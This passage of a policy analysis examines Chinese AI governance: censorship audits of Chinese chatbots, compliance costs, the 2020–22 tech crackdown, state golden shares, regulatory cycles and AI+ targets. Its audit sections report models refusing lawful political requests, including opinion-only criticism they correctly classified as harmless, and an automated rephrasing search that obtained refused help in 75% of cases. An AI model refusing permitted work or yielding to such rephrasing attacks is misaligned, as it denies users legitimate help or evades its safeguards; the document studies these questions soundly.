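In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. They changed only whether the request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in foreign democracies and 29% of those set in invented places. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the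 others.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This resembles what researchers have found in Chinese social media censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism of the government.

The models also refused more requests than that pattern would predict. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when asked only to label the requests, three of the four models correctly identified 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone. A developer might train a model this way if it feared a penalty for one forbidden answer more than complaints about unnecessary refusals, but Liu and colleagues could not establish whether that was the cause.

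Refusals may also reflect broad caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by asking models to write social media posts about 50 harmless political facts and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. It also tested harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. The table gives the share of responses in which a model wrote a post that preserved or strengthened the claim.

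| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China | State propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 62% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | 13% |

Some of Kimi's censorship happened outside the model, since Moonshot's servers rejected 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. GLM 5.2 looked almost uncensored in this test, which was entirely in English. CEIAS tested the slightly older GLM-5 in English and Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive subjects, China's official positions replaced much of the answer in 8% of the English responses and 62% of the Mandarin ones.

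An audit's headline figure depends heavily on its choice of questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a much wider range of subjects, found that DeepSeek refused in under 3% of cases, with the refusals heavily concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. Someone who uses the model for programming may never notice the censorship.

### The cost in capability

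None of these audits measured whether political compliance makes a model less capable. A good experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with political filtering and refusals and once without, and compare the two versions on coding, mathematics and science. No company is known to have published such a comparison.

DeepSeek's test results weakly suggest that complying with political content rules may lower a model's performance. V3 and R1 have the same base model, and R1 did better on most tests, scoring 80% on a mathematics contest where V3 scored 39%. On short factual questions in English, R1 scored 30% and V3 25%, but on a similar test in Chinese, R1 scored 64% and V3 68%. Extra refusals in Chinese could explain that drop, but the scores do not separate political refusals from other refusals or from ordinary mistakes. Even if political refusals caused the whole drop, four points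 on one test of factual recall would be a small loss.

Evidence from ordinary safety training also suggests that training a model to refuse requests need not damage its reasoning. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests and reported that the model kept its reasoning ability. Political training could have a different effect, since it sometimes teaches a model to give answers that contradict the facts it has learned.

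The evidence that these rules make models less useful is stronger. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on topics from cuisine to human rights, and treated Taiwan separately. On sensitive subjects, Kimi K2.5 switched to the Chinese government's official phrasing in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question was about. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon began describing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. CEIAS used an AI model to score the answers and sent the questions through an intermediary service, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, a foreign ministry or news organisation could not rely on a model that does this even occasionally.

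According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and that mentioning a politically sensitive context such as Tibet raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. Political training may therefore have unintended effects on coding. But the extra flaws appeared when the prompt raised a sensitive subject, which most programming work never does.

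### The cost in money and time

The financial cost is even harder to assess because public accounts describe the workload but not its price. The 2024 Wall Street Journal report said that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. The later national standard sets much lower minimums. If each employee could write and check 100 questions a day, ten employees would need 14 weeks to prepare 70,000. That would be a noticeable expense for a start-up but a minor one for a company that trains frontier models. Companies can also hire specialised agencies to help them pass, as Woo reported in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*.

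Compliance work continues after launch, because users invent new ways to mention forbidden subjects. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes this problem on social media platforms, where more repression leaves the software fewer examples of dissent to learn from, so people still have to judge ambiguous cases. Chatbot developers probably face a similar problem. They also have to run a second model on suspicious conversations, which takes computing power that Chinese companies are short of. DeepSeek limits this extra computing by reviewing only conversations that match its keywords.

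Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) made a stronger claim in its headline, but supported it with the same reports about keywords and test questions, which are evidence of extra work but not of delay. The two-month average for filing in Beijing covers the whole procedure, and nobody has published how much of that time is due to political testing. Development continues during the wait, so political compliance delays public release but slows capability gains only slightly, if at all.

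Information control also shields Chinese developers from most foreign competition in their large home market. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the main American models are still mostly unavailable there. The revenue from this protection may be worth more to developers than compliance costs. Protection could also make them complacent, but competition among Chinese companies makes that less likely.

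### One user at a time

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, suggested that Beijing might tolerate a chatbot occasionally telling someone a forbidden fact about Taiwan or Tiananmen because each answer goes to one person, while a social media post can reach millions. They offered this as one possible explanation for the slightly easier rules of 2023 to 2025.

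The labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 fit their argument well. AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Labels do little for a user who already knows the answer comes from a chatbot, but they help other people recognise the content once it circulates and help the authorities trace who spread it. Officials said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in one three-month campaign. The national standard's pass mark, which allows some bad answers, also makes more sense if a single bad answer does little damage.

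However, China does censor private communication. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. Law reports that when a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it, the message never arrived. A chatbot can also help one person reach many others, for example by drafting a petition, the kind of request that Chinese models refuse most often. If millions of people ask a popular chatbot the same question, its answer can reach as many people as a broadcast.

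The rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, apply directly to private conversation. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Their main purpose is to protect users' wellbeing. Scientific American reported that the December 2025 draft would have barred these chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and from producing gambling-related, obscene or violent content.

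Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the draft of China's rules on human-like AI with the final text. The draft covered all human-like AI, while the final rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring and productivity tools. The draft would have required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Protections for children became stricter. The final rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and require parental consent for children under 14.

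Singer and Sheehan's argument therefore explains why regulators gave some rules priority over others, but it doesn't show that they are generally indifferent to private chats. Regulators relaxed a requirement that would have been expensive for companies and tightened one for a group they especially wanted to protect. Neither set of rules limits the training of more capable models.

### Practice for other dangers, or a distraction from them

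Years of political testing have given Chinese companies and regulators routines that could help against catastrophic risk. Companies test models before launch, monitor conversations, retract answers and suspend users. From the CAC's earlier rules, its staff learned what information to request from AI companies and which changes were technically possible. TC260, which writes the content standards, has moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Its 90-page report on them covers 11 threats, proposes eight new standards and includes limits on an agent's autonomy. Concordia AI, a member of TC260's AI safety working group, sees this as a move from ad-hoc warnings towards systematic governance.

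DeepSeek's filter shows that one routine can cover both politics and weapons. But it depends on the user's question containing a listed keyword, so an unusual request for dangerous help could escape review. Filters on a public service also don't cover a model that the company uses only internally. Training a model to refuse is not a reliable substitute. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase political requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and obtained the requested help in 75% of cases.

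The opposite worry is that political compliance takes effort away from safety. The CAC's specialised audit teams have focused on politically sensitive answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers can also count political loyalty as safety. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) treats an answer about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, as a safety matter alongside age discrimination and bribery. A developer can raise a score that combines these topics by teaching the model China's territorial claims, without making it less useful to a criminal.

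The existing data are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues compared political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests, as expected if the distraction argument is correct. But randomly relabelling the models by country produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time, and the original difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

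In Quelle and colleagues' results, too, strong political filtering does not appear to guarantee strong resistance to other misuse. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 both heavily censored claims critical of China, yet DeepSeek wrote posts for 67% of the propaganda requests and Kimi for only 25%. The comparison is only suggestive, because propaganda is a very different kind of misuse from biological weapons.

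Testing the same model on requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, before and after its political training, would provide better evidence. If it refused more of them afterwards, even when testers rephrased them, the training would have carried over to these requests. Staff records could show whether companies hired more safety workers to meet the content rules or moved people away from other risks. It would also help to compare these companies with Chinese developers that sell only abroad and so do not have to file. If political compliance is a distraction, those developers should have more effort to spare for other dangers.

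The most useful evidence about the regulators would be the CAC's unpublished test questions and the backgrounds of the people who judge the answers. A team that includes biologists and security specialists could use its existing access to examine dangerous capabilities, but content reviewers would need to learn new skills first. It would be even more telling if the CAC ordered a company to withdraw a popular model over a non-political danger and the company complied within hours.

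## Crackdowns, party influence and the timing of control

Between late 2020 and early 2022, Beijing stopped some of China's biggest private companies, sometimes within days. These cases are the strongest evidence that it can halt a large firm when it wants to. None concerned dangerous AI capabilities, and the crackdown ended before China had a chatbot industry.

### Four interventions

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. On October 24 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's managers on November 2. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing under its own rules, citing a change in the regulatory environment.

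In the interview *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024), the law professor Angela Zhang says regulators feared that a company of Ant's size could endanger the whole financial system. Ant presented itself as a technology company, which spared it the licences and requirements of a financial one. Investors valued it at about $320 billion, more than JP Morgan and roughly four times what it would have been worth as a financial company. Zhang considers the regulators' concern genuine, although Ma's speech helped make it political. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) attributes the decision to cancel the listing to Xi Jinping personally.

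On December 24, 2020, the market regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba itself for "choose one from two", the practice of making merchants sell on only one platform. *Influence without Ownership* (Doyon, 2021) reports that the regulator also sent investigators to Alibaba's headquarters. The legal basis was the Anti-Monopoly Law's ban on abusing a dominant position. Four months later, the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, a record for a Chinese antitrust case.

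The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, citing the national security and cybersecurity laws, and barred Didi from taking new customers. The CAC was concerned about the security of Didi's data on Chinese passengers and roads. The bar lasted until January 2023.

In July 2021 a directive from the party's Central Committee and the State Council brought down the tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. The directive forced companies teaching school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Its stated aims were to reduce pupils' extra work and its cost to parents. According to Sheehan, Xi had commented on the ministry's plans beforehand.

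Officials thus used a stock exchange's rules, competition law, a security review and a party directive, and each was enough. They could probably find a legal basis to stop an AI company too, even without a law on dangerous AI. Zhang also points out that Chinese agencies are largely free of the strict court review that Western agencies face when they act against big technology companies.

The targets of the tech crackdown were easy for officials to see. Ant had published a prospectus, Alibaba's merchants could complain, and anyone could download Didi's app. Officials have no such view of a company that is training a model or using it internally. The crackdown is therefore good evidence of Beijing's authority and willingness to act, but we can learn little from it about whether officials would notice a dangerous model in time.

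### What the crackdown cost

Most of the available numbers are share prices. According to Zhang, Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% on the first trading day after the one-sentence announcement, erasing over $100 billion of market value, about 35 times the eventual fine. When regulators imposed the fine, the shares rose 7% because investors had feared worse. Over the whole crackdown, Alibaba lost more than 75% of its value.

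Zhang concluded that the crackdown led investors to move money out of consumer internet companies and into strategic technologies that Beijing wanted, which should have helped AI. But it also shrank the companies best placed to compete with American ones and discouraged entrepreneurs. On balance, Zhang thinks it probably widened the gap between Chinese and American technology giants.

That may be right, but share prices cannot establish it, because they reflect what investors expect, not how much research a company does. Over the same years, China also had pandemic lockdowns, a property crisis and American chip controls, while American companies gained from the AI boom. A better test would compare research spending and hiring, before and after November 2020, at companies that officials targeted and similar companies they left alone.

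The founding dates of the leading start-ups do not suggest that fear stopped people from building AI companies. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of five independent developers by the data company WireScreen, dates Zhipu to 2019, MiniMax to 2021 (in the middle of the crackdown), and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun to 2023. But Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, so a future crackdown that left these two with less to invest would also hurt the start-ups that compete with them.

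### Party committees, golden shares and summonses

By early 2023 the government had turned away from heavy fines, which had frightened foreign investors while the economy was weak. It had begun taking small stakes in technology companies instead, according to a Financial Times investigation in The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The Oman Observer opinion article *China's golden tech grab* interprets these stakes as a way to gain information and influence without the economic damage of sudden regulation.

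The party already had members inside the companies. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate a party organisation, and in large firms a committee oversees many smaller cells. China Observers' *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* cites an official count of 1.6 million cells in private companies by 2023 and expert estimates that almost every technology company has a cell. Alibaba had about 200 cells and more than 7,000 party members by 2018. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also have party organisations.

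A party cell gives the party a channel into a company, but its influence on business decisions varies widely. The people in charge are also not necessarily party members. WireScreen examined a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that seven were members. One of the seven was a chief executive, and the rest were officials and laboratory directors. Party discipline, which the leadership uses to control its own officials, does not directly bind a founder who never joined the party.

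A "golden share" is a small state holding, usually 1%, that carries special rights. The best-documented one is at ByteDance. In April 2021, a fund connected to the CAC and two other state groups paid two million yuan for 1% of the company's main Chinese unit. That valued the unit, which held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, at only 200 million yuan, so the price was clearly a formality.

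In return, the state investors could nominate one of the unit's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had supervised online commentary at the CAC. Wu could vote on business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters, but hiring or dismissing the chief censor needed Wu's approval. Wu could also chair the unit's content safety committee or choose its chair.

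These documents suggest that the clearest veto at ByteDance was over content. Golden shares are often described more broadly, as a general veto. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, for instance, Angela Zhang said the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Weibo gave the government veto rights over important corporate decisions. As a director with a vote on investment plans, Wu may well hear about a large purchase of computing power, but nothing in the reported bylaws would let him stop a training run alone.

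State stakes in the other developers differ a lot.

| Developer | Reported state holding | Known powers |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1% of its main Chinese unit | A director, with control over content appointments |
| Alibaba | 1% of a subsidiary, taken in January 2023 to tighten control over its video and browser businesses | A new director, apparently a CAC official |
| Tencent | A stake in a Chinese operating unit, under discussion in January 2023 | Not settled at the time |
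| DeepSeek | 0.28%, through a national AI fund | The only outside stake with a vote |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, spread across 18 government bodies | None of the 18 appears on the share register |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | A group of eight shareholders acting together holds 30.2% |

The figures for the last three come from WireScreen, which traced funds and partnerships back to their owners. The size of a stake does not reliably indicate how much influence it brings. Moonshot has by far the largest state holding by percentage, but pension funds, city finance bureaus and other bodies hold it indirectly and have no obvious way to act together.

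The state's stake in DeepSeek is tiny but more deliberate. In the company's June 2026 funding round, every investor except the national AI fund put its money into a partnership run by Liang Wenfeng and received no voting rights, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Liang still holds most of the company and can easily outvote the fund. A state shareholder can learn about a company's plans and raise objections early, which is equally useful whether the government wants to restrain the company or hurry it along.

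Officials can also summon companies for talks without a formal finding of wrongdoing, and managers know what may follow if they ignore the advice. Officials summoned Ant's managers one day before the suspension. In 2026 the commerce ministry also held talks with leading AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. These talks are useful only to the extent that officials understand the technology. Sheehan cites a report that when CAC representatives first met companies about their algorithms, they understood so little of the technical detail that the companies had to use metaphors. CAC staff have gained experience since then, although mostly with content.

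### A cycle of confidence and control

These powers existed throughout the period, but officials used them much more in some years than in others. According to the 2025 Carnegie Endowment history by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong, because they think the country can withstand the effects. When they feel behind, they loosen control and treat technology mainly as a source of growth. A strong economy also encourages tighter control, because it makes the damage from a crackdown easier to accept.

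Singer and Sheehan divide recent history into four periods.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in some areas | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Action against large companies, first algorithm rules |
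| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak economy | More control and more promotion |

In the first period, the science ministry led AI policy and the CAC played a minor role. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020, Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. Many in the party concluded that China had caught up. The CAC became the leading regulator, and the crackdown followed.

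The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips a month earlier, and it was still unclear how much damage the restrictions would do. Protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out at about the same time, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. Leaders now had technological and economic reasons to give companies more freedom.

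DeepSeek's R1 model restored Chinese leaders' confidence in early 2025, but this time the economy did not also recover. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Beijing promoted AI throughout the economy while requiring labels on AI-generated content and watching DeepSeek's staff and investors more closely. Singer and Sheehan did not predict whether Beijing would favor promotion or control.

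### How companies and scholars softened the 2023 rules

The Interim Measures are the best case for studying this cycle in detail because both the draft and the final text are public. The CAC published the draft on April 11, 2023, and *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) gives its full text in English. Article 4 of the draft required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", which was unworkable because language models sometimes invent facts. Article 7 made companies guarantee the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which comes from millions of websites that nobody can check in full.

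Another clause would have affected development more directly. If a model produced forbidden content, the company would have had three months to prevent it from doing so again, through further training or similar methods. Since users constantly find new ways to get forbidden answers, a company could have faced one such deadline after another.

The scholars who objected held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu had released an invitation-only version of Ernie Bot a month before the draft, so it had a product at stake when it lobbied. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which compares the draft and revised texts, also lists Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk among the companies that seem to have influenced the revision. Research institutes linked to the industry ministry contributed too.

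The comment period closed on May 10. The CAC approved a final version internally on May 23 and published the text on July 10. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the three-month turnaround unusually quick. The deep synthesis rules had taken ten months, though the recommendation algorithm rules took only four.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
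|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies take steps to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Companies guarantee its quality | Companies take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination of service, and fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fines of its own |
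| Security assessment | All public services | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |

Some of these concessions were smaller than they look. The draft's largest fine was about $14,000, and officials can still punish companies under other laws. Narrowing the security assessment requirement made little difference, because the CAC later applied it to every public AI service. A few provisions became stricter. Sun and Zeng note that companies under inspection must now help officials with actual data and algorithms, whereas the draft mainly required descriptions.

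Lobbying may also have helped create the exemption for research and internal use, since Sun and Zeng attribute several of the main changes to comments from companies and legal experts. The arguments at the time were about whether China could have a generative AI industry at all, so probably no one was thinking about dangerous capabilities.

The July text also had six new signatories, after the CAC had issued the draft alone. The CAC had drafted both earlier sets of algorithm rules alone too and added other ministries at the end, so the additions are weak evidence of its declining power, though some observers have read them that way. The NDRC's signature is better evidence, because it had signed neither of the earlier rules and was now listed second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures helps to determine budgets and careers. Sun and Zeng add that the final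 text gave the work of promoting AI to bodies other than the CAC.

Companies had influenced AI rules before, as when Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis". Public opinion can also influence them. In 2020 a magazine article about apps that set delivery workers dangerously short deadlines caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to their draft rules on algorithms. Sheehan concludes that China's AI rules come from bargaining among officials, scholars, journalists and companies more than from orders by top leaders.

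That differs greatly from the treatment of Ant, and Xi's involvement may explain the difference. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally managed the AI rules, as he did the crackdowns on Ant and tutoring. Companies can negotiate with a regulator when the top leadership has set only a general direction, but they would have much less room to do so if Xi decided that a particular model had to be stopped.

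### Does the evidence support the cycle?

The 2023 case fits the thesis only in part. The CAC wrote its strict draft more than four months after ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, so feeling behind did not make the regulator itself more lenient. Scholars, companies and the planners still had to argue against the regulator, though feeling behind strengthened their case.

A larger problem is that Singer and Sheehan have very few cases. Their four periods contain only three turning points, and they drew the boundaries after seeing what had happened. They also have no separate measure of leaders' confidence, so it would be easy to infer confidence from a crackdown and then use it to explain the same crackdown.

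The first two turning points also cannot show whether technology or the economy mattered more, because both indicators were favourable during most of the crackdown and unfavourable after it. But Zhang dates the first clear signals of easing to early 2022, many months before the American chip controls and ChatGPT. A slowing economy is the more likely reason Beijing relaxed its campaign against the platforms, since the easing began too early to be a response to the discovery that China had fallen behind in AI.

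Growth alone does not easily explain when the crackdown began. Officials stopped Ant's IPO and began investigating Alibaba in 2020, when annual growth was only 2.3%. But the economy was already recovering by then, so leaders may have been anticipating stronger growth.

Rules also take years to write, so the date when a rule appears can be misleading. The recommendation algorithm rules belong to the crackdown period, but they grew out of the party's campaign against ByteDance's news apps, which began in 2017, when regulation was supposedly lax. The CAC completed the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. If they had taken a few weeks longer, they would count as tightening during the catch-up period.

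Jiang Zemin's presidency, from 1993 to 2003, came before the four periods and provides another test of the thesis. An article by the scholar Ma on party cells in internet companies describes it as a time when China was trying to catch up with advanced economies, and when restricting internet companies and setting up party cells in them were not priorities. This fits the thesis, but the companies were also small and could not spread much content, so leaders had less reason to worry about them. Companies' success makes them more threatening to leaders and also makes the country more confident, and the historical record does not separate the two effects.

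### Other explanations for the swings

Angela Zhang explains the same swings without relying on technological confidence. Her model has three parts, which she calls hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Power is concentrated at the top, and regulators look to leaders for signals. When leaders favour an industry or send no clear signal, regulators do very little, and problems build up. Once leaders clearly want action, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and does too much. Leaders are slow to learn of the damage because bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up. When they do learn of it, policy swings back.

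In Zhang's view, China's handling of Covid followed a similar course, with slow action at first, then severe lockdowns and finally a sudden end to the restrictions. This gives the model some support, since confidence in Chinese technology can hardly explain lockdown policy. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), an article on the platform crackdown, Zhang again attributes volatility mainly to the leaders' chronic lack of information. Some commentators had attributed the crackdown to political infighting, but Zhang puts more weight on the hierarchical system itself (HKU Bulletin, 2022).

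Rivalry among agencies is another possible explanation. Sheehan describes ministries as highly competitive and always trying to get their own policies adopted. This helps explain why the CAC wanted to lead on AI and why the NDRC's arrival changed the 2023 rules, but it explains the timing less well. Financial, competition, internet and education authorities all tightened control within nine months of each other in 2020 and 2021. Rival agencies would not normally move together like that unless they were responding to the same signal from above.

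These explanations are largely compatible. Confidence could influence what signal leaders send, hierarchy could explain why agencies overreact to it, and rivalry could determine which agency writes the rules. But they imply different responses to a dangerous AI model. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the chance of restraint depends on whether China feels ahead or behind. In Zhang's, it depends mainly on whether something has alarmed the leadership. She predicted in *High Wire* that AI regulation would stay lax "until something really bad happened".

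### What 2026 adds

It is hard to say how confident China's leaders feel in 2026. State media have reported that the gap with American AI is almost closed, while Liang Wenfeng has put it at up to two years. Xi may believe either estimate, or that China is behind in chips and ahead in applying AI. The economic and technological signals that moved together before 2025 still diverge.

Policy is also mixed. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes a government that pushes AI companies to overtake foreign rivals while imposing increasingly complex rules on them. Xi has called for China to prevent problems before they arise. The CAC has run larger enforcement campaigns against AI products, and Beijing has tightened controls on AI staff and technology that might go abroad. Yet the CAC is also approving public AI services faster than ever. Its final rules on AI companions were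 narrower than the draft, much as the generative AI rules were in 2023.

Control over the big platforms has also tightened again, but more predictably. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a list of 49 prohibited practices, such as manipulating platform rules and controlling merchants' prices. Authorities have been trying out the list in the hotel and restaurant industries. A company can read such a list and change its behaviour before officials punish it, whereas Alibaba's investors had only one sentence to go on in 2020. If this approach lasts, it would weaken the claim that Chinese regulation can only be very lax or very harsh.

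Zhang's prediction has held up so far for generative AI. In *The Platform State*, a Sinica Podcast conversation recorded in mid-2026, she and the management scholar Alex Yang still described Beijing's approach as a light touch. They expected much closer regulation of AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. The 2026 measures restrict what AI products show the public and what may leave the country, but they do not stop a company from training a stronger model. Beijing seems to adjust different kinds of control separately, so the pattern is hard to describe as tightening or loosening.

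If Singer and Sheehan are right, Beijing is least likely to restrain a company when it is racing to catch up, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to cut short its safety testing. A Chinese developer that caught up might face more control, but past experience suggests that officials would focus on political content, data and ownership, and would need a separate reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

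Under Zhang's account, China could suddenly restrain its AI firms even while it is behind. A serious accident could bring an intervention as fast as the one against Didi, and officials who had ignored the problem for years might then overreact. But leaders would first have to learn of the accident, and the company and its local government would both have reasons to play down a failure inside a laboratory. Such a failure might also be less visible than a prospectus or a speech by Jack Ma.

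## State funding, targets and demand as pressure to build faster

The Chinese government reviews chatbots and puts directors on company boards, but it also wants AI companies to produce results. National leaders announce a goal but rarely tell a company which model to build. Provincial and city officials then compete to show progress towards the goal. In return for helping those officials, companies get money, contracts, cheap computing power and political access.

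Liaoning, a north-eastern province known for heavy industry, is a typical case. When Beijing began promoting AI throughout the economy, Liaoning set a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027, centred on the cities of Shenyang and Dalian, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. An AI company that opens an office in Shenyang now helps local officials meet that target.

Superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a field report from an AI conference in Shanghai. To attract companies, local governments offer office space, faster logistics and some computing power. They also offer meetings with city and provincial leaders, which companies often value most. A stronger model may count as innovation, but a factory that uses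 an existing model well can help with all four measures.

### From the 2017 plan to AI+

The 2017 national AI plan set industry targets alongside its goal of world leadership by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan also includes a "market-dominant" principle, under which companies choose the technical route while the government plans, supports and regulates. Local governments already ran hundreds of venture capital funds that they could redirect towards AI, so the plan did not need new funding mechanisms.

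The AI+ initiative is the State Council's programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. It was little more than a slogan in early 2025, but that August the State Council set numerical targets for it in a document available in English as CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025).

| Deadline | Target | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan, related industries above 1 trillion | 2017 plan |
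| 2025 | Core industry above 400 billion yuan, related industries above 5 trillion | 2017 plan |
| 2027 | Use of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% | AI+ |
| 2030 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan, related industries above 10 trillion | 2017 plan |
| 2030 | Use of new smart devices and AI agents above 90% | AI+ |

Every number in the table measures the size of an industry or the use of a product. The plans' aims for capability, such as reaching "world-leading levels", include no numerical target that officials could fail to meet. Even the adoption targets are loose. The State Council did not specify whether it meant 70% of people, companies or devices, so local officials can probably choose a way of counting that suits them.

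A later policy for manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is more specific. In CSET's translation, it calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in the sector, specialised models for every industry, and the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The planners evidently expect a few strong general models and a very large number of users.

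The AI+ document also supports work on more capable models. It encourages research on new model architectures, more efficient training and very large computing clusters. It also promises long-term "patient capital", more government procurement, and better rules for sharing risk and exiting investments. Those rules could matter to state fund managers, who may avoid risky AI companies if a loss would end their careers.

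### General AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, gives AI a much higher priority than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, counted 30, which is still far more than six.

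The plan has one short passage on general AI. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, it calls for actively exploring pathways towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, or general-purpose AI, a system with many uses. The next sentence is about developing general and industry-specific models together, using valuable applications to improve them.

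Readers disagree about how much this passage matters. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more because its priorities usually affect promotions. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, noted in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report left out general AI. She thought this suggested a longer-term goal that was not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

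The goal of exploring a pathway puts little pressure on anyone because it has no deadline, budget or measure of success. An official could meet it by funding a small university institute. The 70% adoption target gives officials far more reason to act.

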